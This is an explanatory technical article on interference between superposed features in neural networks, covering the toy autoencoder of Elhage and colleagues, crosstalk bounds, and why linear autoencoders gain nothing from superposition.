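# Interference between superposed features and how nonlinearities suppress it

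## Features, directions and the toy model

In superposition, a neural network layer stores more properties of its input than it has dimensions by giving those properties overlapping directions. Because of the overlap, when one property is present, it adds an unwanted contribution to the readout of another, called interference. The harm this does depends mainly on how often the properties occur together and on whether a nonlinear function suppresses the interference. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training a very small network on artificial data, and much of the exact knowledge about interference comes from that network.

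### Features as directions

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into a list of numbers at each layer, called the layer's activations. If a layer has m activations, the list is a vector in m-dimensional space, and each coordinate corresponds roughly to one neuron.

A feature is a property of the input whose value the network represents. Examples from *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) include whether a text is a question, whether it is about dogs, and whether a number should come next. The value depends only on the text, so the feature exists whether or not any model represents it. A more precise definition has proved hard to find. Elhage and colleagues considered three. The first, any function of the input, includes odd mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second, any property that humans understand,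 excludes properties that networks have discovered but people have not. They wrote with the third in mind, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they conceded that this definition is slightly circular.

The working assumption about storage is that each feature i has a direction w_i in activation space, and that the activation vector h is the sum of these directions, each scaled by the value x_i of its feature:

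h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + … + x_n w_n

In a layer with two dimensions, "is in French" might have the direction (1, 0) and "is a question" the direction (0, 1). A French question then gives h = (1, 1) and a French statement gives h = (1, 0). To read a feature back, we take the inner product of h with the feature's direction, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. A neuron in the next layer computes the same kind of weighted sum, which is the main reason Elhage and colleagues give for expecting networks to store features as directions. Only the step from feature values to activations has to be linear. Earlier layers may need a lot of nonlinear computation to work out whether a text is French.

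Researchers call this assumption the linear representation hypothesis, and it holds for many features but not all. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects the evidence on both sides. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes, which are weighted sums fitted to read a property off the activations, distinguished black stones from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. Probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%, so the network did represent the stones linearly, but by owner rather than color. The survey also lists days of the week that lie on a circle, numbers that lie on a spiral, and relations such as company to chief executive for which one study found no linear representation. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is meaningful only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset.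 The question does not arise in the toy model because the linear sum is built in.

### Sparsity and importance

Most features are absent from most inputs. Few sentences mention Martin Luther King, and few image patches contain a dog's head. A feature is sparse if its value is usually zero. Its activation probability, p, is the chance that it is nonzero on a given input.

Sparse autoencoders give some idea of the scale in real models. They are auxiliary networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes dictionaries of up to 34 million directions trained on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one direction that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. On average, fewer than 300 directions were active on any one token (a word or piece of a word), or less than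 one in 100,000 for the largest dictionary. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides dictionaries of up to a million directions for Google's Gemma 3 models, with between 10 and 150 active at once.

These figures partly reflect the researchers' choices, because the training procedure penalizes active directions and McDougall and colleagues chose their targets in advance. In the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained, about 65% of the directions never became active over ten million tokens. Even so, the few active directions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, which is decent evidence that a small number of features capture much of the activation on any one token.

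Features also differ in how much they matter. A floppy-ear detector helps an image classifier a lot in telling dog breeds apart, while other features barely change the result. In the toy model, Elhage and colleagues represent this difference by multiplying the squared error on each feature i by its importance, I_i.

### Two definitions of superposition

Elhage and colleagues define superposition as a layer representing more features than it has dimensions. An m-dimensional space has room for at most m directions that are all at right angles to one another, so if a layer represents more than m features, some of their directions must overlap. The definition does not specify what a layer must do to represent a feature.

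Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, offer a stricter version with two conditions. A set of features is in superposition if, first, the direction of every feature in the set has a nonzero inner product with the direction of at least one other. Second, a single decoder, meaning one fixed procedure that takes h and returns estimates of the feature values, must recover every feature in the set to within a chosen tolerance. They measure recovery by

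R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the estimate) / (variance of the feature)

which is 1 for a perfect estimate and 0 for one no better than always guessing the feature's average. The decoder may be nonlinear.

The two definitions can disagree. If the first is a bare count of directions, a hundred directions in a plane satisfy it even when no decoder can tell which features are present. Conversely, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the stricter conditions can hold for a set of no more than m features. For example, two directions at 60 degrees in a plane overlap, and a decoder can recover both values exactly, but the layer had room to make them orthogonal. The case worth studying satisfies both definitions, with more features than dimensions, overlapping directions, and values that a decoder can still recover.

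Neither definition involves neurons. Many neurons in trained networks are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. Superposition would explain this, since features that outnumber the neurons cannot each have their own. But a polysemantic neuron does not necessarily indicate superposition.

A rotation shows why that fails. Shi and colleagues start with two features stored along the two neuron axes, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each neuron responds to one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and each neuron's activation then depends on both features. The inner product of the two directions is still −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so a readout along the first direction still returns the first feature with nothing of the second mixed in. Both neurons are now polysemantic, but there is no superposition or interference.

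Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, sets this kind of mixing aside as trivial because rotating a representation leaves its geometry unchanged. Mixing without superposition can also come from random starting weights. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which such weights put several features on the same neuron, although the layer had space for all of them. Establishing superposition therefore requires examining the inner products between feature directions and testing whether the feature values can be recovered.

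### The toy autoencoder

Both tests are difficult in a trained language model because nobody knows the true list of features. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing the features. Their model is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow layer.

The input x is a list of n feature values. Each value is independently zero with probability 1 − p, and otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a distribution that Elhage and colleagues say is an arbitrary choice. One can think of x as the activations of an imaginary larger network with one neuron per feature. Experimenters often report the sparsity, 1 − p, instead of p, so "90% sparsity" means p = 0.1.

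The encoder multiplies x by a matrix W with m rows and n columns, where m is smaller than n:

h = Wx

Column i of W is the direction w_i, so this is the weighted sum of directions from before. The decoder multiplies h by the transposed matrix Wᵀ, which amounts to taking the inner product of h with each feature direction in turn. The model therefore reads every feature along the direction it used to write it, an arrangement known as a tied readout. It then adds a constant b_i, the bias, to each result and applies ReLU, the function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

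x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The bias allows the model to output the average value of a feature it has dropped, and a negative bias can also remove small errors from the readout. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss

L = Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

where the sum runs over all features and all training inputs. Nothing in this set-up specifies which features to keep or where their directions should point. The comparison model is the same in every respect except that it omits the ReLU, so its output is Wᵀh + b.

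For example, a model can represent three features in two dimensions with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and no bias. The second and third features form an antipodal pair, meaning that they point in opposite directions. For the input x = (0.5, 0.8, 0), the hidden vector is h = (0.5, 0.8), and its inner products with the three directions are 0.5, 0.8 and −0.8. The ReLU sets the last one to 0, so the reconstruction is perfect. The linear model outputs −0.8 for the third feature, which is absent, giving a squared error of 0.64. However, if the second and third features are both 0.8, they cancel in h, and the ReLU model returns zero for both.

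The output depends on W only through WᵀW, which stays the same when the hidden space is rotated. Individual hidden neurons therefore have no special meaning in this model, so researchers inspect WᵀW instead. Its diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the feature directions, which are close to 1 for a fully represented feature and close to 0 for a dropped one. Its off-diagonal entries are the overlaps between different feature directions.

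### What the first experiments found

In their first experiment, Elhage and colleagues used 20 features and 5 hidden dimensions. They set the importance of feature i to 0.7^i, so the twentieth feature was about a thousandth as important as the first.

At every level of sparsity, the linear model represented the five most important features, each in its own dimension, and dropped the other fifteen. It did this because, for independent features, a linear readout loses more from overlap than it gains from an extra feature. The ReLU model learned the same solution on dense data, where every feature is always active, but stored more than five features once they became sparser. The less important features shared dimensions first, in antipodal pairs, while the most important ones kept their own dimensions. At high sparsity, all the stored features overlapped with others in arrangements that were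 no longer simple pairs, and negative biases appeared. A model four times the size, with 80 features, 20 dimensions and importance 0.9^i, gave essentially the same results. An interactive web page, *Toy Model of Superposition*, lets anyone rerun the smaller experiment with activation probabilities from 1 down to 0.001.

Later work has repeated the basic finding. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, rebuilt the model from scratch with 32 features, 8 dimensions and 95% sparsity. The model kept 22 features and dropped the 10 least important. Bal also found that a model can falsely appear to use superposition if it hasn't trained for long enough. With 20 features and 20 dimensions, features don't need to share dimensions, yet at 99% sparsity about 82% of them appeared to be in superposition after 1,500 training steps. The effect was gone after 8,000 steps. Sparse features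 appear in few training examples, so the model takes longer to learn them.

The result does not depend on differences in importance. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) used 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features, with an average of 50 active per input. Narrow models still left some features out altogether. But the models represented more than m features at every width tested, and once the hidden layer was wide enough, though still far narrower than 10,000, they represented all of them.

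The easiest case to picture is five features of different importance in two dimensions, because one can draw their directions as arrows on a page. Elhage and colleagues found that on dense data the model represented only the two most important features, with arrows at right angles. At 80% sparsity it represented only the four most important, as two antipodal pairs along perpendicular lines. At 90% sparsity it represented all five, with arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

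The sequence is plausible because features are active together less often as sparsity rises. The features are independent, so both members of an antipodal pair are active on only 4% of inputs at 80% sparsity and 1% at 90%. The chance that two or more of the five features are active together drops from about 26% to about 8%, which makes collisions rare enough for the model to fit in one more feature. Unlike the pairs, however, the pentagon produces positive interference. Neighbouring arrows in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so arrows of length 1 have an inner product of about 0.31. When one feature is active, the readouts of its two neighbours therefore rise by almost a third of its value, and a ReLU alone does not remove a positive error.

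## What interference is and why it cannot be avoided

The false readings in the pentagon come from the arithmetic of reading one direction out of a sum of several. Suppose a layer's activation vector is

h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + … + x_n w_n + ξ

where ξ (the Greek letter xi) is whatever the n features leave unexplained. A linear readout estimates feature i by taking the inner product of h with a readout direction v_i. Shi and colleagues split the result into three terms:

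v_i · h = (v_i · w_i) x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (v_i · w_j) x_j + v_i · ξ

The first term is the signal, which is the feature's own value multiplied by the inner product of its direction with the readout direction v_i. The second is the crosstalk, or interference, which is the sum of the same product for every other active feature. The last term is the residual, which covers noise and any features missing from the list. The toy model has no residual because its features are known and nothing else enters h. In a trained model, the split between crosstalk and residual depends on the list, because when researchers identify a new feature, its contribution moves from the residual to the crosstalk.

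With a tied readout, v_i = w_i. If the direction has length 1, the signal is exactly x_i, so the error consists only of crosstalk and residual. For example, suppose two features have unit directions with an inner product of 0.6. If the first feature is absent and the second has the value 0.5, the readout of the first is 0.3. If the first has the value 1 instead, its readout is 1.3.

Amplifying the activations doesn't help, because doubling h doubles both the signal and the crosstalk (Vompa, 2026, *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*).

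### Why some overlap is forced

The toy model's matrix WᵀW, known as the Gram matrix, contains the inner products between feature directions, where entry (i, j) is w_i · w_j. With a tied readout, row i therefore gives the weight of each feature in the readout of feature i. The diagonal entry scales the signal from feature i, and the off-diagonal entries, the overlaps, scale the crosstalk from the other features.

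Some overlap is unavoidable once n exceeds m. For directions of length 1, we can calculate the minimum total squared overlap using the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches vectors along certain axes.

1. The diagonal entries are all 1, so they sum to n. This sum, the trace, also equals the sum of the eigenvalues.
2. At most m of the eigenvalues are nonzero. As Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, explain, the Gram matrix shares its nonzero eigenvalues with WWᵀ, which has only m rows and m columns.
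3. The squares of all the entries of the Gram matrix add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues. When at most m numbers have to sum to n, their squares have the smallest possible sum if all m equal n/m. That smallest sum is m(n/m)² = n²/m.
4. The diagonal accounts for n of this total. The squared overlaps must supply the rest:

Σ_{i≠j} (w_i · w_j)² ≥ n²/m − n = n(n − m)/m

Each pair appears twice in the sum, once in each order. The sum is smallest exactly when the directions are spread evenly over the hidden space, an arrangement called a unit-norm tight frame.

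Dividing by the n(n − 1) ordered pairs gives the average squared overlap. The largest overlap cannot be smaller than the square root of that average, which gives the Welch bound:

max |w_i · w_j| ≥ √((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

For n much larger than m, the right-hand side approaches √(1/m). With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least 0.03.

When five features in two dimensions form a regular pentagon, each direction overlaps with its two neighbours by 0.309 and with the two more distant directions, at 144 degrees, by −0.809. The squares are 0.095 and 0.655, so each feature has a total squared overlap of 2 × (0.095 + 0.655) = 1.5. The total for all five is 7.5, which equals the lower bound of 5 × 3/2, so no other arrangement of five unit directions in a plane has a lower total.

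The pentagon does not reach the Welch bound of √(3/8), or about 0.61, because its overlaps are unequal. Three directions at 120 degrees reach both bounds because every overlap is −0.5.

The bound on total squared overlap also does not determine how the overlap is distributed. For four directions in a plane, the total must be at least 4. Two antipodal pairs at right angles reach this minimum, and so do four directions at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. In the first arrangement, each feature overlaps with only one other, and that overlap is negative. In the second, each feature overlaps with two others with a magnitude of 0.71, and three of the four overlaps are positive. A linear readout has the same total squared overlap in both cases, but a ReLU removes negative crosstalk on absent features, so the first arrangement works much better with a ReLU.

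A network can get around this bound in two ways, but neither eliminates interference. It can shorten some directions, which means representing those features weakly or dropping them altogether. It can also read features along directions different from those used to write them. The inner products then form the matrix VᵀW, where the columns of V are the readout directions. Perfect readouts would require this matrix to be the n-by-n identity, but its rank is at most m, and Shi and colleagues show that its squared differences from the identity must add up to at least n − m.

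For the pentagon, that minimum is 3, compared with 7.5 for the tied readouts. The best readout multiplies every tied readout by 0.4. This reduces the crosstalk from a neighbour from 0.309 to 0.124, but it also reduces the signal from 1 to 0.4, so the ratio between them is unchanged.

### Overlap and realized interference

Many writers use "interference" to mean the overlap between feature directions. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) defines two features as interfering when their directions are not orthogonal, and Prieto and colleagues use the term for the first condition in their definition of superposition. But overlap is a property of the weights, which stay fixed after training, while crosstalk changes with the input because an overlap with an absent feature contributes nothing.

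*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that expected interference depends on both the inner products and how often the interfering features are present. For features whose value is always 0 or 1, feature j adds a squared error of (w_i · w_j)² to the readout of feature i whenever j is active. If j is active with probability p_j, its average contribution is p_j (w_i · w_j)². An antipodal partner has the largest possible overlap, but if it is active on 1% of inputs, its average contribution is only 0.01. A feature with an overlap of 0.2 that is active on half of all inputs contributes twice as much (0.02).

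Realized crosstalk isn't always harmful either. Suppose two features always have the same value x, and a model stores both in one dimension, each with a weight of 0.71. Each readout receives a signal of 0.5x and crosstalk of 0.5x, which add up to the correct value, x. Prieto and colleagues found a less extreme version of this in autoencoders trained on word occurrences, where "December" helps reconstruct "Christmas". Independent features have no such correlation, so crosstalk between them acts as noise.

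### How large the crosstalk is in many dimensions

Trained layers have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and there the individual overlaps can be small. Random directions give a useful estimate of the combined effect. If u and w are independent random unit vectors, their inner product averages zero, because w is as likely to point one way as the other. Its average square is 1/m, because the m squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1 and, by symmetry, each has the same average. If k other features are active with value 1, the crosstalk is the sum of k such inner products. Independent contributions add their variances, so the total variance is k/m and the standard deviation is

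√(k/m)

Guo and colleagues use a more general formula, in which the variance is the number of active features times the average squared value times the average squared overlap. In the toy model, values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so the average squared value is 1/3 and the standard deviation falls to √(k/3m).

A feature with value 1 has to be distinguishable from this noise. In 1,000 dimensions with 10 features active, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, so an absent feature reads above 0.5 only when the noise exceeds five standard deviations. If the noise is normally distributed and there are 10,000 features, this happens to at least one absent feature on about three inputs in a thousand. With 100 features active, the standard deviation is 0.32, and more than 500 absent features would read above 0.5 on a typical input.

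The total number of features does not appear in √(k/m). It matters only because more features mean more chances of an unusually bad reading, and this effect is logarithmic. Vompa proves that, for random directions, a given set of k active features with values of at most 1 and no residual, the crosstalk on every readout stays below a tolerance ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

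With 10 active features, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, about 1,160 dimensions are enough for 10,000 features, and about 1,530 are enough for a million.

This guarantee covers a typical combination of active features. Some combinations do much worse because their crosstalk all has the same sign, so the total can grow in proportion to k instead of √k. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng proved (cited in Shi et al.) that a single linear readout that works for every combination needs a width nearly quadratic in k.

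Learned directions are not random, but the estimate still seems fairly accurate. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) shows that, for unit directions, optimal placement is hardly better than random placement unless the number of features approaches 2^m. The toy models in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) learned overlaps of around √(1/m) between their strongly represented features. Guo and colleagues treated crosstalk as bell-shaped noise of this size and closely predicted the loss of their trained 10,000-feature models. This evidence all comes from artificial features that occur independently. Features in language often occur together, and their directions cluster, so √(k/m) is at best a baseline for them.

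### Alternating and simultaneous interference

Crosstalk can make an absent feature look present or change the reading of a feature that is present. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) calls the first alternating interference and the second simultaneous interference. In alternating interference, only one of two overlapping features is active, and the network has to detect that the other is inactive. In simultaneous interference, both are active, and the network has to recover the right value for each.

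Suppose two independent features, A and B, are each active (1) with probability p and 0 otherwise. The table gives the tied readout of A for a positive and a negative overlap.

| Active features | Probability | Readout of A, overlap 0.5 | Readout of A, overlap −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0 |
| B only | p(1 − p) | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| A only | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1 |
| Both | p² | 1.5 | 0.5 |

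With the positive overlap, the network must distinguish 0.5 from 1 under alternating interference, and a threshold between the two is enough. Under simultaneous interference, it must treat 1 and 1.5 as the same value while still rejecting 0.5. Gurnee and colleagues argue that this is much harder for common activation functions, whose output keeps rising with their input.

The thresholding argument works best for features that are either present or absent. If A can take any value between 0 and 1, a readout of 0.5 could come from A at half strength or B at full strength, and no threshold on that readout can distinguish the two cases.

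The two kinds of interference also become rarer at different rates. If each feature is independently active with probability p, exactly one of the two is active with probability 2p(1 − p), which is close to 2p when p is small, and both are active with probability p². Halving p therefore roughly halves how often one feature is active alone and quarters how often both are active. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* gives the example of an antipodal pair in which each feature is present 1% of the time. With a ReLU, the arrangement is useful on about 2% of inputs and fails on 0.01%.

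The benefit of representing a feature is also proportional to p, since reading a feature helps only when it occurs. Sparsity alone therefore leaves the ratio of that benefit to the harm from alternating interference about the same, so a nonlinearity has to remove the false readings. The harm from simultaneous interference, however, shrinks relative to the benefit as features become rarer. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that simultaneous interference largely determines whether a model uses superposition.

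That conclusion needs care when there are many features, because p² applies to only one pair. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, with 10,000 features and an average of 50 active, a given pair is active together on only 0.0025% of inputs. But there are about 50 million pairs, so an average input contains around 1,250 active pairs. Other features are therefore almost always active alongside an active feature, and the crosstalk on it depends on k and m much as it does for an absent feature. Simultaneous interference becomes negligible only if features that overlap substantially are rarely active together.

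Active features can also combine to produce a false reading. If the pentagon's directions are numbered in order and only features 1 and 3 are active, each with the value 1, then each has a readout of 1 − 0.809 = 0.191. Feature 2 is absent but receives 0.309 from each of them, so its readout is 0.618, higher than theirs. The vector w_1 + w_3 is exactly what feature 2 would produce alone at the value 0.618, so no decoder can distinguish the two inputs using only h.

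### Features that never occur together

Mutually exclusive features provide a test of the distinction between simultaneous and alternating interference. They are never active together, whatever p is, so only alternating interference can occur between them. If simultaneous interference is the main obstacle, models with a nonlinearity should readily represent such features in shared dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues trained toy models to represent two sets of two features in two dimensions. When only one feature in each set could be active at a time, the models placed the two features in a set in opposite directions. When the two features in each set were always active together, the models placed them at right angles. With exclusive features in opposite directions and the two sets at right angles, a ReLU readout is exact on every input, even when the features are common. A linear readout still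 gives a false value of −x for one feature whenever its partner has the value x. As expected, exclusivity therefore removes interference between two active features in a set, but not the interference of an active feature with its inactive partner.

Language contains very many mutually exclusive features. Only one two-word sequence can end at a given token, so "social security" and "prime factors" never occur at the same position. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that detect 21 such compounds in the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the early layers, they found many neurons that responded to a compound but not to either of its words in other phrases. These neurons also responded to many unrelated word sequences.

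Adding the activations of three neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination in the data. All three respond to that compound, but their other triggers differ, so the compound's total is higher than the rest. The network therefore handles alternating interference, the only kind that remains between these features. This result is weaker evidence for the prediction than the toy experiment, because compounds are also rare and either present or absent, and both properties make superposition easier whether or not the features are mutually exclusive.

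## Why linear autoencoders gain nothing from superposition

The Pythia neurons that detect "social security" apply a nonlinear activation function, and the toy models that stored exclusive features in opposite directions used a ReLU. A linear autoencoder has no nonlinearity, so when it compresses n independent features into m dimensions, it cannot reach a lower squared error than it would by keeping the best m features and dropping the rest.

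### The argument for independent features

The encoder is h = Wx, as before, and the decoder is x′ = Vᵀh + b, with V = W if the readout is tied. Suppose first that every feature has variance 1 and equal importance.

1. The bias takes care of the averages. For any W and V, the best b makes every output correct on average, so we can subtract each feature's average from its value and ignore b.
2. The output is then x′ = Mx, where M = VᵀW. Everything passes through m hidden numbers, so M has rank at most m.
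3. The error is x′ − x = Dx, where D is M minus the n-by-n identity matrix. The features are independent and average zero, so products of two different features average out. The expected squared error is therefore the sum of the squared entries of D.
4. Because M has rank at most m, there are at least n − m perpendicular unit vectors u for which Mu = 0. For each of them Du = −u, which has length 1. The squared entries of a matrix add up to the total squared length of its outputs over any complete set of n perpendicular unit vectors, so the error is at least n − m.
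5. A model that gives m features a dimension each and drops the others has an error of 0 on every kept feature and 1 on every dropped one. Its total error is exactly n − m.

Packing can therefore tie with dropping features but cannot beat it.

The bound also limits the recovery score R². When each feature has variance 1, its R² is 1 minus its squared error, so the n scores add up to at most n − (n − m) = m. Rescaling a feature does not change a readout's best R², so the limit holds for independent features of any variance. A linear autoencoder can therefore divide a total R² of at most m among the features, with at most 1 for each.

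Dropping feature i adds I_i Var(x_i), its importance times its variance, to the loss. Recovering it with a score of R²_i removes a fraction R²_i of that loss. Since the scores can sum to at most m, the loss for unequal features is lowest when the m features with the largest I_i Var(x_i) each get a score of 1 and the others get 0. If the smallest I_i Var(x_i) among the kept features is greater than the largest among the dropped ones, every other allocation gives a strictly higher loss.

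This explains why the linear model kept the five most important features in the 20-feature experiment by Elhage and colleagues, where all features had the same variance. The fifteen features it dropped account for about 17% of the loss of a model that stores nothing, so storing them as well could lower the loss, but not with a linear readout.

The third step requires the features to be independent. If they are correlated, the products do not average out, and overlap can help even a linear model.

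### Sparsity changes only the scale of the loss

Nothing in the argument depended on how often the features are active. The squared error of a linear map involves only the averages of feature values and of products of two values, so the data affect it only through their means, variances and covariances. A toy-model feature with activation probability p has mean p/2 and variance

p/3 − p²/4

Each feature's variance is 0.083 for p = 1, 0.031 for p = 0.1 and 0.0033 for p = 0.01. Making all the features rarer multiplies every variance by the same factor. The loss shrinks, but the best solution stays the same, which is why Elhage and colleagues found that a well-trained linear model learns the same weights at every sparsity level. Even replacing the sparse features with Gaussian ones, which are practically never zero, would not change the expected loss of any linear autoencoder if the means and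 variances matched.

As with alternating interference, rarity reduces both the harm from false readings and the benefit of storing a feature by the same factor. Sparsity matters only when it differs between features. A rare feature then has lower variance than a moderately common one, so the linear model drops it first if the two are equally important.

The features' means do matter if the model has no bias. Take two features in one dimension, both always active and uniform between 0 and 1. Without a bias, storing one and outputting zero for the other gives a total expected squared error of 1/3, the mean square of the dropped feature. Storing both along the same direction, each with a weight of 0.71, makes both outputs equal to the average of the two values and reduces the error to 1/12. The shared direction captures the features' common positive mean. Adding a bias removes the advantage,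 because the model can then store one feature and output the other's mean, which also gives an error of 1/12.

Shi and colleagues describe a calculation that Tom McGrath published as a comment on *Toy Models of Superposition*, which found this arrangement in a ReLU model without a bias. It appeared at low sparsity, when both features were important. The weights and inputs are all nonnegative there, so the ReLU has no effect and the model is effectively linear.

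### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose three independent features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, have to share two dimensions. If their directions have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart, every overlap is −0.5. A tied readout estimates the first feature as

x_1 − 0.5x_2 − 0.5x_3

The signal is correct, but the crosstalk has a variance of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for each feature. The total error over the three features is 1.5, whereas dropping one feature gives a total error of 1.

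Shorter directions reduce the error. If we multiply all the inner products by a factor c, the error per feature becomes

(1 − c)² + c²/2

where the first term is the loss of signal and the second is the crosstalk. The sum is lowest at c = 2/3, which corresponds to directions of length 0.82. Each feature then has an error of 1/3, and the total is 1, the same as for dropping a feature.

The new readout, (2/3)x_1 − (1/3)x_2 − (1/3)x_3, is x_1 minus the average of all three features, so the model keeps the differences between the features and loses their average. Dropping the third feature also loses one independent number out of three. The two approaches tie because, when the features have equal variances, the total error doesn't depend on which number is lost.

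The table adds the arrangement in which the second and third features form an antipodal pair.

| Arrangement, with a tied linear readout | Error on features 1, 2 and 3 | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| Third feature dropped | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Antipodal pair, length 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 |
| Antipodal pair, length 0.71 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |
| 120 degrees apart, length 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 120 degrees apart, length 0.82 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 |

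Keeping the directions at full length causes more error as the number of features grows. For n unit directions in m dimensions, the minimum total squared overlap is n(n − m)/m, which is also the minimum error when the features have variance 1 and the readout is tied. Shi and colleagues note that this error is n/m times that of the best separate readout for the same directions. Once n exceeds 2m, it is also greater than n, the error of a model that stores nothing. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the error is at least 90,000 for tied unit directions, 10,000 for storing nothing, and 9,000 for keeping 1,000 features.

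A separate readout avoids the excess by scaling its estimates down. A tied model can do the same by shortening its feature vectors, so tying the readout does not raise the lowest achievable error.

Elhage and colleagues' statement that superposition is "never optimal in a linear model" needs qualifying for equal features, because a model with overlapping feature directions can also reach the lower bound of n − m. M reaches the bound whenever it is an orthogonal projection onto an m-dimensional subspace, meaning that it returns the part of x in the subspace and discards the rest. Keeping m features is one such projection, but there are infinitely many others, and nearly all of them have overlapping feature directions. A linear model trained on equal features will therefore usually end up with overlaps.

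When features were always active, Elhage and colleagues found that a ReLU model with 400 equal features and 30 dimensions also stored arbitrary directions that did not line up with individual features.

However, these overlaps do not make many more than m features readable. A total R² of 30 spread over 400 features averages 0.075 per feature. If we count a feature as recovered only when its R² is at least 0.9, a linear readout can recover at most m/0.9 independent features, about 11% more than the number of dimensions. For equal features, overlap can occur without changing the loss. If dropping the features on either side of the cutoff would increase the loss by different amounts, the best solution has no superposition.

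### What training finds

Work on principal component analysis shows that training a linear network with one hidden layer will not settle on a packed arrangement or miss a better one that exists, although it may stall before reaching the best solution.

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a dataset varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. The first m directions span the principal subspace. *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* (Baldi and Hornik, 1989) proved that the best linear autoencoder projects its input onto this subspace. For independent features with different variances, the principal directions are the features themselves, so the best linear autoencoder keeps the m features with the highest variance, as in the earlier rule.

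They also described every other critical point, meaning a setting of the weights where the loss has no slope. All of them are saddle points, where some small change to the weights still lowers the loss. With 20 inputs and 5 hidden units, there are 15,504 ways to choose five principal directions. One choice gives the minimum and the other 15,503 give saddle points, as do the solutions that use fewer than five directions.

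Two independent features in one dimension show why there are no traps. Suppose the first has variance 2 and the second variance 1, and a tied model stores them with weights cos θ and sin θ. The error is

2 sin²θ + cos²θ

If the model starts by storing only the second feature (θ = 90°), the error is 2. Rotating towards the first feature lowers the error to 1.5 at 45°, where the two features share the dimension equally, and to 1 at 0°, where only the first remains. Sharing the dimension is therefore better than storing only the second feature but worse than storing only the first. If both variances were 1, the error would be 1 at every angle, so equal features tie, as before.

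Adding linear layers does not create poor local minima. *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (Kawaguchi, 2016) proved a 1989 conjecture that every local minimum of the squared loss is global in linear networks of any depth and width. Deeper networks do have some saddle points that are nearly flat in every direction, where training could slow down.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, worked out how training gets to the solution. They studied networks with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and split the relation between input and output into independent modes, each with a strength s_i. If the task is to output each feature multiplied by its own factor, the modes are the features and the factors are their strengths. Up to a constant, gradient descent then minimizes

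Σ_i (s_i − v_i · w_i)² + Σ_{i≠j} (v_j · w_i)²

Minimizing the first sum aligns each feature's writing and reading directions and lengthens them until their inner product equals s_i. Minimizing the second pushes each feature's writing direction toward orthogonality with the reading directions of all the other features. Because the second sum consists of squares, positive and negative overlaps of equal size increase the loss equally.

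If the hidden layer is too narrow for all the modes, the only stable solution is the one with the strongest modes. Strong modes are also learned sooner, since the time to learn a mode is roughly inversely proportional to its strength, s_i. Learning follows an S-shaped curve for each mode, with a long plateau and then a rapid rise. Saxe and colleagues found that networks with a tanh activation followed similar curves on one task with tree-structured data, but expected the similarity to depend on the task.

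The minimum determines the product VᵀW but only partly determines V and W themselves. Multiplying W by any invertible m-by-m matrix leaves the output unchanged if the decoder applies the inverse. A linear autoencoder therefore finds the principal subspace, but its hidden units generally do not correspond to individual principal directions.

Plaut (2018) reported an apparent exception, recovering the individual principal directions from a trained linear autoencoder. The result surprised Kunin, Bloom and colleagues and led to their paper *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019). Plaut's code included a common penalty on the squared size of the weights, which explained the result. Kunin and colleagues proved that with this penalty, the decoder is the transpose of the encoder at every critical point. The only remaining freedom is a rotation of the hidden space, so a standard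 matrix decomposition of the decoder reveals the principal directions. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) removes the rotation too, by penalizing each hidden unit with a different strength.

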